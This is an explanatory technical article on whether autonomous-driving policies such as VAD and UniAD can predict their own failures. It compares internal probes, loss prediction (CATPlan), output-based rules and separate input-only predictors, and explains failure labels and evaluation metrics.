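# Can a driving policy predict its own failures, or does it need a separate predictor?

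## What counts as a driving failure and what a predictor may read

A driving policy is a learned model that turns sensor data into a planned path for a car, or directly into steering and speed commands. Even good policies sometimes fail, and a warning a few seconds before a failure could give a person or a backup system time to take over. A failure predictor is a model or rule that provides this warning by scoring how likely the policy is to fail in the next moments. Engineers disagree about what information it should use. Some use the numbers inside the policy's network, some use only the planned path, and some train a separate model on scenes and how the policy performed in them. These approaches are hard to compare because researchers use both "failure" and "separate" in several senses.

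### From camera images to a planned path

Suppose a car is driving down a city street at 10 metres per second, with a navigation command to go straight. A delivery van is stopped on the right, partly in the lane, and a cyclist is coming the other way. The driving policy is VAD (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which plans directly from camera images.

VAD works from the last two seconds of images from six cameras, which together cover the full circle around the car. An image network turns the images into features, and VAD gathers these into a bird's-eye view, a grid of 200 by 200 cells covering an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), such grids became popular because they put cameras, lanes and objects into one spatial frame. VAD uses 300 "agent queries" (lists of numbers that the network fills in) to detect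 other road users from the grid, here the van and the cyclist, and predict where each will go. Another 100 "map queries" trace lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings. A final query represents the car itself and draws first on the agent queries, then on the map queries. A small network combines the result with the command and, optionally, the car's current speed and motion, and outputs a plan of six points, half a second apart, reaching three seconds ahead.

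The network's activations are all the values it computes between the images and those six points. There are so many that predictors usually read only a selection, such as the 512 numbers in VAD's car query after its two rounds of gathering information.

VAD learns mostly by imitation. Its main planning loss is the average gap between the planned points and the points where a human driver actually went:

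L = (1/T) Σ |V(t) − V̂(t)|

Here V(t) is the human's position at step t, V̂(t) is the planned position, and T is the number of steps. Jiang and colleagues add penalties for plans that come too close to other road users or to the road edge, or that run against the lane direction. VAD outputs six points however hard the scene is, and none of this estimates how reliable the plan is.

### Failure labels

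To train or test a predictor, someone has to mark each moment as a failure or a success. The simplest way is open-loop testing, which scores plans against recorded drives without ever letting the policy steer. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, did this for VAD on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. The policy and the recordings stayed the same while the definition of failure changed, and so did the failure rate:

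| Label | What makes a frame a failure | Share of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement or collision | The plan averages over 2 m from the human's path, or hits a road user that the human's path misses | 31.4% |
| Cross-track error | The plan ends over 1 m to the side of the human's path | 31.5% |
| Along-track error | The plan ends over 1 m ahead of or behind the human | 79.2% |
| Clearance | The planned car comes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 12.8% |
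| Boundary contact | The planned car touches the road boundary where the human's does not | 15.3% |

The delivery van shows how such labels can disagree. Suppose the human driver held 10 metres per second and passed the van with 60 centimetres to spare. One plan follows the same line at 8.5 metres per second. It falls 0.75 metres further behind every half second, so the average gap over the six points is about 2.6 metres and the final gap is 4.5. This plan fails by displacement and by along-track error, although the car only drives a little slower, stays on the road and hits nothing. Under the clearance label, it also fails if the car reaches the van within the three seconds, but so would the human's own drive. A second plan keeps the human's speed but runs 70 centimetres further to the right. It hits the van, even though its displacement is small and its cross-track error is under a metre.

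A label based on deviation from a human driver measures disagreement, and only some disagreement is dangerous. It also favors any predictor that reads the plan, because the label is computed partly from the plan. Clearance and boundary contact are better in this respect because they depend on other vehicles and on map geometry that the plan does not contain.

The same conflict appears across whole datasets. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested UniAD, another end-to-end policy, with and without an optional last step that pushes the plan away from other road users. The step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of contact with the curb from 1.72% to 7.83%. They also fed VAD a false speed reading of zero. VAD then produced nearly stationary plans, which rarely leave the road, so its curb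 contacts fell from 2.47% to 1.23%. However, the average displacement grew from 0.37 to 6.16 metres, and collisions rose from 0.33% to 7.98%.

Short plans can inflate a policy's results in other ways. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares six released policies and finds that their ranking by open-loop error does not hold in scenes at a new site with a pedestrian near the car's path. One kind of policy in that comparison appears safe simply because it plans to travel a shorter distance.

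In closed-loop testing, the policy drives the car, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 220 simulated routes and counted collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. It labeled a frame positive if one of these events happened at that moment or within the next two seconds. These labels are closer to what a warning should predict, because they refer to something that happened to the car. But they don't show when the trouble began. Two seconds before a crash, the policy may already have committed to a bad path, or it may still have had a good one.

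A safety requirement can also serve as the label. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) give the example of an aircraft that must stay within 5 metres of a runway's centreline while taxiing. Subtracting 5 from its distance in metres gives a number that is positive when the aircraft breaks the requirement and, when negative, shows how close it is to doing so. They also point out that a mistake inside the system need not make the system fail. For example, a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance from it has made a harmless error.

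The best-known label for failure on public roads has been the disengagement, when a vehicle leaves autonomous mode and, usually, a human takes over. California's former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases in which the technology detected a failure or safe operation required the test driver to take control. In practice, the count also included precautionary and routine interventions, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the state dropped the requirement and concludes that it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The replacement counts only takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from doing its part of the driving reliably. The new rules were approved on April 28, 2026, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen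 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

A nervous test driver might disengage the policy well before reaching a van that it would have gone around without difficulty. A predictor trained on disengagement records therefore learns partly when the policy fails and partly when test drivers get nervous. Disengagement rates are also a poor basis for safety claims. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue against basing such claims on the trend in disengagements per mile, though they consider forecasts of that trend useful for planning.

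### What a predictor may read

An input-only predictor uses the least information. While the car is driving, it reads only the camera images and perhaps the weather or the type of road. It has no access to what the policy is computing, but it may have been trained on records of the policy's past failures. From those records, it might have learned that the policy handles vans parked in the lane badly.

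A predictor that can also read the policy's training data can check whether the data includes, for example, a half-blocked lane with an oncoming cyclist, or measure how much the current scene differs from the closest training example. Companies that buy a policy from a supplier often don't have this data.

An output-based predictor reads the policy's output. In the street scene, this is the six planned points and perhaps how much they have shifted since the last plan. Advani and colleagues give their predictor 24 numbers: twelve for the plan's coordinates, nine for the car's own state and three for the command. The last two groups are inputs to the driving system, but anyone operating the car has them, so output-based predictors usually read them along with the plan.

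An internal predictor also reads activations. It is often a probe, a small model trained to read one fact from a frozen network, in this case whether failure is near. A probe could in principle detect that the agent queries represented the van only weakly, which the finished path might not show.

Two other sources of information are harder to place on this scale. Someone with the training data and enough computing power can train several copies of the policy and compare their plans. If three copies plan to go around the van and two plan to stop behind it, this ensemble disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine what to do. Policies that produce language, including some vision-language-action models (policies built on a model trained on images and text), can also be asked how confident they are. The answer is an output like any other, but it is about the policy rather than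 the road.

A policy's outputs need their own class because they fit both the internal and the external category. They result from all of the policy's internal computation, but an outsider can record them without opening the network. This matters in practice because, as Sharifi and colleagues point out, firms that assemble autonomous systems often buy components from third parties. These firms can observe what each component emits but have no access to its weights, architecture or training data. A separate class also prevents two unsupported conclusions. If a predictor does well by reading the planned path, classing the path as internal would make the result look like evidence for opening up the network, and classing it as external would make the policy's computation look irrelevant.

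### Three meanings of "separate"

Asking whether a policy needs a separate predictor runs together three questions, and the answers can differ for one and the same system.

A predictor can be separate from the policy in what it reads, as above, or in whether it shares the policy's weights, the learned numbers that determine what a network computes. The probes of Liang and colleagues have between 800 and 2,300 parameters of their own and leave the policy unchanged, so they are separate in the second sense, but they cannot work without the policy's activations. Published descriptions do not always make clear whether weights are shared. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, describe driving and failure prediction as sharing most layers of a network, yet train the two models on separate datasets.

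For safety, it matters most that the predictor's errors are independent of the policy's. Suppose that in 1,000 scenes, the policy overlooks a hazard 100 times and the predictor overlooks one 50 times. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 5 scenes should contain both. If low sun blinds the one camera that both rely on, as many as 50 scenes could contain both, and the predictor would then miss every hazard that the policy missed because of the sun. These are shared blind spots, cases in which the policy fails and the predictor misses the failure for the same reason. They can occur even when the two networks share no weights, because both may use the same camera or the same training data, or may have been trained without scenes of snow.

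The word "introspective" adds to the confusion because it suggests a look inward, but researchers often apply it to predictors that never examine the policy's internals. Advani and colleagues describe one such predictor, by Kuhn and colleagues (2020), as working from vehicle state and counts of detected objects and treating the driving system as a black box. Such a predictor models the policy's track record. The label also doesn't establish whether a predictor has privileged access, meaning information that the system can use but an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs cannot.

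### Learning from failures and flagging novelty

Predictors also differ in how they produce their scores. A supervised predictor learns from examples that pair what it could read at some moment with whether the policy then failed. It needs a record of failures, and it learns to predict whatever its designers chose to label as failure. The examples should come from drives that the policy did not train on, because a policy does unusually well on its own training data and would look too reliable.

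A novelty score uses no failures at all. It measures how unlike the training data something is. Advani and colleagues compress each set of features to 128 numbers and then fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, 32 or 64 of them, to the training examples. The score of a new frame x is

s(x) = −log p(x)

where p(x) is the density that the fitted mixture assigns to it. Frames far from every cluster get high scores. To turn the score into an alarm one still has to choose a cut-off, and Advani and colleagues do use failure labels for that step.

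A novelty score and a supervised predictor can each use either images or activations, but they make different mistakes. A novelty score may flag a strange billboard next to an empty road, which is harmless. It may also miss a crowded junction at rush hour because the scene is familiar, even though the policy may fail there every week. A supervised predictor can learn to expect failures at the junction, but it may give no warning of a kind of failure that its training records do not contain.

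### How researchers score the predictors

Most studies report one or both of two numbers, and a small example shows what each rewards. Take ten scenes, in two of which the policy fails. Two predictors, A and B, rank the scenes from most to least alarming:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | failure | success | success | failure | successes |
| Predictor B | success | failure | failure | success | successes |

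AUROC is the chance that a predictor scores a random failure above a random success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With two failures and eight successes, there are 16 pairs to compare. Predictor A ranks one failure above all eight successes and the other above six, so it gets 14 of the 16 pairs right, an AUROC of 0.875. Predictor B ranks each failure above seven successes, so its AUROC is also 0.875.

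Average precision asks how many alarms are genuine. Going down the list, one notes at each failure what share of the scenes so far were failures, and then takes the mean. Predictor A scores 1/1 at its first failure and 2/4 at its second, for an average of 0.75. Predictor B scores 1/2 and 2/3, for an average of 0.58. By this measure A is clearly better, because its top alarm was real. In a large dataset a guessing predictor scores about the failure rate, which would be 0.2 here. (With only ten scenes, luck pushes the expected value up to 0.37, one reason to distrust average precision on small samples.)

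AUROC and average precision also change differently when failures become rare. If every successful scene is replaced with ten just like it, 2 scenes in 82 are failures. Both AUROCs stay at 0.875, but A's average precision falls to 0.55 and B's falls to 0.13, because ten false alarms now come before B's first real failure. Driving failures are rare in most data, so a predictor with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

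Average precision therefore means little without the failure rate next to it. A value of 0.30 would be slightly worse than guessing on VAD's displacement-or-collision label, where 31.4% of frames are failures, but more than twice as good as guessing on its clearance label. Scores also depend on the time window. Liang and colleagues tested one trained probe on a policy called DriveTransformer and changed only how far ahead a failure could be and still count. Extending the window from one second to three raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a close relative of average precision, from 0.176 to 0.315, while AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.803. More frames counted as positives with the longer window, and the added ones were probably harder to recognise because they were further from the event.

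Neither number measures how much warning a driver would get. To measure this, Liang and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of safe frames trigger an alarm, which allows up to three minutes of false alarms per hour of safe driving. They then report the share of failures preceded by at least one alarm and the average warning time, counting a missed failure as zero seconds.

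## The case for reading the policy's own signals

Engineers who favor internal predictors argue that an outside predictor, because it is trained separately from the policy, handles unfamiliar scenes differently. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) make this point in *ThirdEye* about predictors that judge a driving system only by its camera images. When the two models differ, the predictor will raise alarms in scenes the policy handles well and, more dangerously, give no warning in some scenes where the policy fails. For example, a novelty score can be high for a strange but harmless billboard and low at a familiar junction where the policy often fails.

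Stocco and colleagues add that predictors of this kind react only to corrupted or unfamiliar images. If a policy fails because of poor training or a bug in the network, the images may look normal. Their tool therefore scores maps of the pixels that influence the policy's steering.

This argument is strongest against outside predictors that have no information about the policy. A predictor trained on the policy's past failures could learn, for example, that the policy handles parked vans badly. But it would still have to infer the policy's response to the current scene from similar scenes, while an internal predictor can read that response directly.

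Failures are rare, so a predictor has few of them to learn from. A network that starts from raw images must learn to recognise vans, lanes and moving cyclists before it can learn which combinations of them lead to failure. The policy already computes features for all of this, so an internal predictor can start from those features and learn only the last step. A small model might manage that with few failure examples. This works only if the features the policy computes for driving also distinguish its good plans from its bad ones, which has to be tested.

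### An early attempt with saliency maps

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) ran an early test in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained their policy, PilotNet, on 54,000 images. PilotNet is a small network that turns the image from a single front camera into a steering angle. For each image, they then computed a saliency map, a grey picture that is brightest where the image most influenced the network. They built the map from the policy's activations by averaging them within each convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image for local patterns), then enlarging and multiplying the averages layer by layer until they reached the size of the image.

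The failure predictor had the same architecture as PilotNet but took the saliency map as input instead of the camera image. It learned to predict PilotNet's error, the difference between PilotNet's steering angle and the reference angle for that frame. An accurate policy makes too few mistakes for the predictor to learn from, so Mohseni and colleagues produced the maps with a deliberately undertrained PilotNet.

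They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe and compared the predictor with one trained on camera images:

| Steering angle | Unsafe errors caught from saliency maps | Unsafe errors caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The saliency maps helped most on gentle curves and not at all on the sharpest turns, perhaps because PilotNet had no route information. At a junction, its input did not show which way the driver was about to turn, so it often made large errors there. Seeing a junction in the camera image is then enough to predict a large error. On a gentle curve, the image gives fewer clues, and the policy's response to it is more informative.

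These results are preliminary, as Mohseni and colleagues say. They report the share of unsafe errors caught but not the rate of false alarms, so the map-based predictor may have caught more errors partly by raising more alarms. They also had to copy PilotNet's convolutional layers into the predictor to get it to train, perhaps because a saliency map carries less information than the original image. That fits the argument about reusing the policy's features, but it also means that the predictor used the policy's layers as well as its saliency maps.

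### Predicting the policy's loss

Loss prediction reads the policy's activations more directly than turning them into a picture and training another image network on it. A loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, such as the gap between VAD's planned points and the human driver's path. Engineers can compute the loss for recorded drives, where they have the right answer, but not for a car on the road. Loss prediction trains a small second network to estimate the loss from the activations, without the right answer.

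Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CATPlan*, trace the idea to Yoo and Kweon (2019), who used it to choose which examples were worth labeling. The method starts by running the policy f on a recorded scene x and keeping both its output ŷ and some of its internal features h:

(ŷ, h) = f(x)

The next step compares the output with the recorded answer y to get the loss:

ℓ = L(ŷ, y)

Engineers do this for every recorded scene and store the pairs of h and ℓ. They then train the small network g to predict the loss from the features, by minimising

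Σ D(g(h), ℓ)

where D measures how far the prediction is from the true loss. On the road there is no y, but g needs only h. A high value of g(h) means that the policy is probably making a mistake.

In the original form of the method, the two networks train together on a combined loss:

L(ŷ, y) + λ D(g(h), ℓ)

The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. Training on that term can change the policy's features to make its loss easier to predict, possibly at the expense of its driving, so Kirchhof and colleagues stop the term from changing the main model. An even simpler option is to freeze the policy, store its features and losses once, and train g afterwards. The policy then drives exactly as before, and g trains quickly because the large network doesn't have to run again.

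Loss prediction had done well outside driving. According to Xiong and colleagues, predicting the loss directly beat the unsupervised methods in a benchmark of eleven ways to estimate uncertainty in image models. Loss prediction also lets engineers choose which kind of error to warn about, such as collisions alone. Ensemble disagreement, by contrast, can rise because the copies of a policy favor slightly different speeds on an empty road, which hardly matters for safety.

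### How CATPlan predicts a collision

Xiong and colleagues applied loss prediction to VAD and UniAD. Both policies train on many losses at once, for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning, and often repeat a loss at several layers. The study predicted only one of these losses, the collision loss at the last layer of the planning module, which penalises a plan that comes too close to the recorded path of another road user.

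The size of this loss is a poor measure of how bad a collision would be, because it doesn't account for speed. A plan that clips the corner of the delivery van gets the same penalty at walking pace as at 10 metres per second. CATPlan therefore treats the task as a yes-or-no classification. Its module outputs the probability that the loss indicates a collision, rather than an estimate of the loss's size.

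CATPlan uses the policy's query for its own plan and its queries for other road users as features. These are the last features before the policy produces its planned path and its forecasts of where others will go. Each road user has several sets of features, one for each possible future, such as a cyclist riding on or stopping. CATPlan first merges these sets into one list of numbers per road user.

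It then relates the plan to the road users through attention, an operation that takes a weighted average and computes the weights from the data. In simplified form, with p for the plan's features and aᵢ for those of road user i:

sᵢ = (Qp · Kaᵢ) / √d

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

z = Σᵢ wᵢ Vaᵢ

Q, K and V are learned matrices, and d is the length of the lists that the first formula compares. The score sᵢ measures how relevant a road user is to this plan, and the second formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the van scores 2, the cyclist 1 and a parked car behind the policy's own car 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The van then contributes two-thirds of the summary z. A small network turns z into a collision probability.

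If the policy decides to wait behind the van, p changes, and so do the weights and the probability, even though the same road users are present. Xiong and colleagues also tried a simpler module without attention, which did worse, probably because it didn't relate the plan to individual road users.

CATPlan relies on the separate features that VAD and UniAD compute for each road user while planning. Other policies may not compute such features. The release notes *openpilot 0.11* describe a different design for driver-assistance software from the company comma. One network outputs lane lines, road edges and information about the car ahead, but the software only displays these outputs, apart from a fallback that uses the information about the car ahead. A small transformer (a network built around attention) learns to choose the driving actions. An internal predictor for such a policy might have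 to find the relevant information in activations that are not separated by road user.

### Collisions in simulation

Xiong and colleagues first tested CATPlan in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that renders new, realistic camera images from recorded nuScenes streets. The simulator adds a vehicle that threatens to collide with the policy's car and is either stationary, coming from the side or approaching head-on. The policy plans, a controller moves the car, and the simulator renders the next images from the new position. Collisions made up 46% of the test examples.

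For comparison, they wrote a rule that uses only the policy's outputs. At each step of the plan, the rule places a bell-shaped cloud of probability around every position where the policy forecasts another road user. It then finds the density of the cloud at the position planned for the car. The highest density over all steps k and road users a is the risk score:

R = max Σₘ πₘ N(xₖ; μₐₖₘ, kσ₀I)

Here xₖ is the car's planned position at step k, μₐₖₘ is the road user's forecast position in its m-th possible future, and πₘ is the probability of that future. N is a normal (bell-shaped) density, about as wide as the car at the first step. Its variance grows in proportion to k because forecasts further ahead are less certain.

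The second comparison was a small network that reads the plan's features but not those of other road users.

| Predictor | What it reads | AUROC | Average precision | Precision at 30% recall | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Planned path and forecasts | 0.494 | 0.431 | 44.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Small network | Plan features | 0.647 | 0.565 | 56.0% | 56.4% | 58.8% |
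| CATPlan | Plan and road-user features | 0.706 | 0.667 | 77.2% | 67.5% | 59.4% |

CATPlan's average precision is 55% higher than the rule's, the improvement Xiong and colleagues report in their abstract. But the rule did no better than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5 and an average precision of about 0.46.

One possible reason is that the formula tends to give lower scores to later steps. As a cloud spreads out, its peak gets lower, and by the sixth step it is only a sixth as high as at the first. With steps of half a second, a car forecast to be exactly in the planned path in three seconds can score no higher than a car forecast to be nearly two standard deviations away in half a second, which may only be passing in the next lane. A better rule could correct for this using the same outputs.

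Adding road-user features and attention raised AUROC from 0.647 for the small network to 0.706 for CATPlan, and the gain came almost entirely from the clearest cases. With each predictor's threshold set to catch 30% of collisions, 77% of CATPlan's alarms were correct, against 56% for the small network. With thresholds set to catch 70%, the shares of correct alarms were practically equal.

Even CATPlan would raise too many false alarms for a driver to tolerate. In 1,000 test examples with 460 collisions, catching half the collisions would produce 230 correct alarms. At a precision of 67.5%, there would also be about 111 false alarms, or roughly one for every five safe examples. Liang and colleagues limited their probes to a false alarm rate of one in twenty.

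The results also don't show whether CATPlan did better because it reads activations. Unlike the rule, it reads features instead of outputs, and it also learned from examples. Xiong and colleagues chose the features because these come just before the outputs and might contain more information. Testing that idea requires a trained predictor that reads only the outputs, meaning the planned path and the forecasts, and neither comparison model is one. In a 2026 revision, Xiong and colleagues renamed the module RiskMonitor, strengthened the rule and compared monitors that read only the features with monitors that also read the outputs. Advani and colleagues also compared internal predictors with stronger baselines in their 2026 audit.

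### Collisions in recorded drives

CATPlan did much better on nuScenes, the collection of ordinary recorded drives. For VAD it reached an AUROC of 0.922, against 0.612 for the original rule. Nobody crashed in these recordings, so a collision here means that the plan conflicts with the path another road user actually took. That road user could not react to the plan.

Such conflicts are rare in ordinary driving, so a network that never predicted one would be right nearly all the time. Xiong and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the safe examples into groups and adding all the collision examples to each group. They trained one copy of CATPlan on each group and averaged the copies' predictions. With 100 collisions, 10,000 safe examples and ten groups, each copy would train on all 100 collisions but only 1,000 safe examples.

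They also gave collisions more weight in training and reduced the influence of examples that the network already classified well. For a collision to which the network assigns probability p, the loss is

−α(1 − p)² log p

where α is the share of safe examples in the group, 0.91 in this case. Safe examples get the remaining weight of 0.09. If the network already gives a collision a probability of 0.9, the squared factor is 0.01 and the example hardly matters. At 0.5 the factor is 0.25, so training concentrates on the cases that are still uncertain.

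With these measures, CATPlan caught half of the collisions in the recorded drives at a precision of 45.6%, so slightly more than half of its alarms were false. If 100 out of 10,000 plans led to a collision, it would catch 50 and raise about 60 false alarms. Those 60 would be 0.6% of the safe plans, a far lower rate than in the simulator. Precision is still lower than in the simulator because so few plans lead to a collision.

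CATPlan's greatest weakness was that its performance dropped on driving sequences it had not trained on. Xiong and colleagues identify the differences between sequences as the main limit on its accuracy. Neighboring frames of one drive are nearly identical, so a single dangerous encounter can supply dozens of near-duplicate collision examples, and a predictor can learn to recognise the street instead of the danger. To reduce this risk in the simulator, Xiong and colleagues never used the same sequence for both training and testing. But NeuroNCAP builds on only ten recorded sequences, and they used about 70% of the data for training, so the module probably learned from about seven streets.

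This weakens the argument that an internal predictor needs few failure examples. The policy's features may spare the predictor from learning what a van looks like, but it still needs examples of failures from many places. This also complicates the argument of Stocco and colleagues. An internal predictor reads the policy's features, but it learns to link them to failures through separate training on separate labels, so it can generalise differently from the policy, as an outside predictor can.

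### A car that the plan ignored and a bus that nobody detected

One case from the 2026 revision shows when reading the policy's features helps. The policy detected another car and still planned a path into it, but RiskMonitor flagged the danger. The policy's features represented both the car and the plan. The planning module had failed to act on the conflict between them, but a module trained only to recognise such conflicts could find it.

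Internal prediction seems best suited to this kind of failure, but the case does not prove that a predictor needs activations. VAD and UniAD also output their forecasts for the road users they detect, so a good rule that compares the planned path with the forecast for that car might find the same conflict.

In the other case, the policy failed to detect a bus, and RiskMonitor missed the danger too. The module gets information about other road users only through the features that the policy computes. If none of these features represents the bus, the attention step has nothing to give weight to, and the plan looks safe. Some trace of the bus may have survived in earlier activations, such as the bird's-eye-view grid, but CATPlan and its successor start from later features.

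The policy and its predictor both missed the bus, which shows a drawback of having a predictor that follows the policy closely. Stocco and colleagues want a predictor that generalises the same way as the policy, because differences cause false alarms and missed failures. But a separate detector that generalised differently might have found the bus in the same camera images.

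## The case for a predictor that sees only inputs and outcomes

An engineer who has watched a car get into trouble at fifty similar junctions can expect trouble at the next one without knowing anything about the car's software. Supporters of input-only predictors want to automate this judgement by recording the scenes a policy encounters and how it performs in them, then training a separate model to recognise the scenes where the policy tends to fail.

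Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, tried an early version of such a predictor on a drone that flew between trees using a single front camera. The drone's software estimated how far away the trees were and chose one of 78 short flight paths. Glare or a fast turn could spoil the estimates. Daftry and colleagues argued that a second model might recognise such an image as difficult even when the first could not estimate the distances correctly.

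To get training labels, the researchers mounted a stereo camera, which measures distance more reliably, next to the drone's single camera. For each image, they used the stereo measurements to calculate the share of flight paths that the single-camera software had correctly marked as free or blocked. The failure predictor learned to estimate this share from the images and the motion between them. In forest tests, the drone made evasive movements whenever the predictor rated an image as unreliable. It flew about 1,000 metres on average before a crash or a pilot's intervention, further than without the predictor. The predictor also identified bad distance estimates better than the software's own uncertainty did.

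The approach assumes that failures cluster in recognisable situations. Hecker and colleagues expected them in heavy traffic, at complex junctions and in bad weather. Their policy failed mostly at junctions, on sharp bends, in congestion and among pedestrians. *CorrectAD* (2025) sorted an end-to-end planner's collisions into categories. Experts described the causes of a sample of failures, and a language model summarised what each group of similar descriptions had in common. Only predictions about new scenes can show whether these groups help with warnings, because any set of collisions can be sorted into groups.

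A company can also use an input-only predictor with a policy it has bought and can't inspect, because the predictor needs only records of test drives. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, adds that safety drivers label failures without extra work whenever they take over. He also points out that a policy's overconfidence can't mislead a predictor that learns from outcomes, because a failure is recorded as a failure even if the policy was confident.

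Such a predictor could also use sensors that the policy lacks, such as radar or a camera mounted at a junction. Few studies have tested this advantage. Daftry and colleagues used the stereo camera only to produce labels, and in flight the predictor used the same single camera as the drone's software.

### Hecker's two-second warning

Hecker and colleagues applied the idea to road driving in 2018. They believed theirs was the first attempt to predict the failures of an automated driving model. Their policy received four front-camera images, taken a quarter of a second apart, and the car's recent speed and steering angle, and it output a speed and steering angle for the present moment. The data were about 150,000 short sequences of human driving in Switzerland.

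The policy failed at a given moment if

|A − Â| ≥ Tₐ or |S − Ŝ| ≥ Tₛ

A and S are the human's steering angle and speed, and Â and Ŝ are the policy's. The thresholds Tₐ and Tₛ set how large a difference counts as a failure. Hecker and colleagues tried three pairs: 5 degrees and 2 km/h, 7 degrees and 3 km/h, and 10 degrees and 5 km/h. The angles are measured at the steering wheel, which turns much further than the car's front wheels, so 5 degrees is a small correction.

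The predictor had to predict whether such a failure would occur at any point in the next two seconds. For example, a moment counted as hazardous if the policy's speed was off by 6 km/h a second and a half later.

Hecker and colleagues split the sequences into three equal parts. They trained the policy on the first, ran it on the second to collect failures for training the predictor, and tested both on the third. They didn't reuse the first part for the predictor, which would have saved data, because the policy's errors on its own training data were too small to be realistic.

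Suppose a policy steers badly at 3% of the junctions it trained on and at 20% of new ones. A predictor trained on the familiar junctions would learn that junctions are nearly safe. If the policy's errors were smaller on training scenes than on new ones by the same factor in every kind of scene, the predictor would still rank scenes correctly, and engineers could lower the alarm threshold to compensate. But a policy can memorise some scenes more easily than others. For example, it may have trained on three snowy streets and reproduce the human's steering perfectly on all of them. The records then contain no failures in snow, so the predictor learns that snow is safe.

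To test the predictor, Hecker and colleagues ranked scenes by predicted hazard and handed the worst ones to a human driver. They compared this with handing over at regular intervals for the same share of the driving time. The table gives the gain in safety for each definition of failure:

| Share driven by the human | 5° or 2 km/h | 7° or 3 km/h | 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 23.1% | 52.5% |
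| 25% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 153.7% |
| 40% | 34.9% | 116.2% | 349.9% |

The gain seems to compare the numbers of failures that remain. Regular handovers covering a quarter of the driving should leave about 75% of the failures. A gain of 153.7% would then mean that the predictor left about 30%. (If the gain referred to failures avoided, the last figure in the table would mean avoiding more failures than there were.)

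The gains are smallest for the strictest definition of failure. Hecker and colleagues suspect that random variation in human steering matters too much under that definition. The policy's average steering error was 3.66 degrees, so with a threshold of 5 degrees, many ordinary deviations that nothing in the scene explains probably count as failures.

The predictor also beat dropout, a method for estimating the policy's uncertainty. Dropout runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. Hecker and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since their predictor had learned from actual failures and the dropout method had not.

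Hecker and colleagues also conclude that predicting failure is easier than predicting the right driving decision. Their policy, like PilotNet, had no route information, which makes junctions easy for the predictor. If drivers choose equally often among three exits, the policy can pick the right one only a third of the time, while a predictor that always expects failure there is right two-thirds of the time. The predictor loses this advantage when the policy receives a navigation command, as VAD does. Hecker and colleagues left policies with route information to future work, so their result doesn't show that the claim holds for those policies.

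This predictor seems to have been separate from the policy. Hecker and colleagues describe the two as sharing layers but using separate training data. However, they trained three failure predictors, one for each pair of thresholds, and kept a single policy. That is hard to reconcile with shared layers, because training those layers on failures would have changed the policy. Kuhn also describes the predictor as a second network that reads only sensor data.

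The two models probably had the same design and the same kinds of input but different weights. It is unclear whether the predictor was initialized from the policy's trained weights. If it was, it started with some of what the policy had learned about roads, and the study is weaker evidence that a predictor can work without the policy's network.

### Six months of BMW test drives

Kuhn and colleagues tested the approach on real autonomous cars in papers from 2020 and 2021, which Kuhn's dissertation brings together. BMW provided recordings from six months of test drives on city streets and highways around Munich. The recordings contained 2,549 disengagements, some triggered by the safety driver and others by the car's own safety system. Kuhn kept the ten seconds before each disengagement and added an equal number of randomly chosen ten-second stretches of successful driving. For the later experiments,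 he used a slightly different set with 2,624 disengagements.

Kuhn built predictors from three kinds of data, each covering the last three seconds. The motion data were the car's speed, steering angle, rate of turn, and forward and sideways acceleration. Each planned path had 30 points covering the next three seconds, and the car revised the path ten times a second. Kuhn made the camera data by subtracting front-camera images taken one second apart, which highlighted moving objects and removed most of the unchanging road. He combined predictors by averaging their failure probabilities.

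| What the predictor reads | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| Motion and planned paths | 81.1% | 0.883 |
| Motion and images | 88.2% | 0.953 |
| Planned paths and images | 88.8% | 0.956 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The combination of all three still predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds before a disengagement, and raised false alarms in fewer than 15% of the successful stretches.

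Camera images contributed the most. Adding them to motion and planned paths raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, while adding planned paths to motion and images raised it by less than one. Planned paths were mainly useful for early warnings. A car may replan its path around an obstacle several times while still driving straight, so the trouble appears in the plans before the motion. In the last three seconds, motion was slightly more informative than planned paths.

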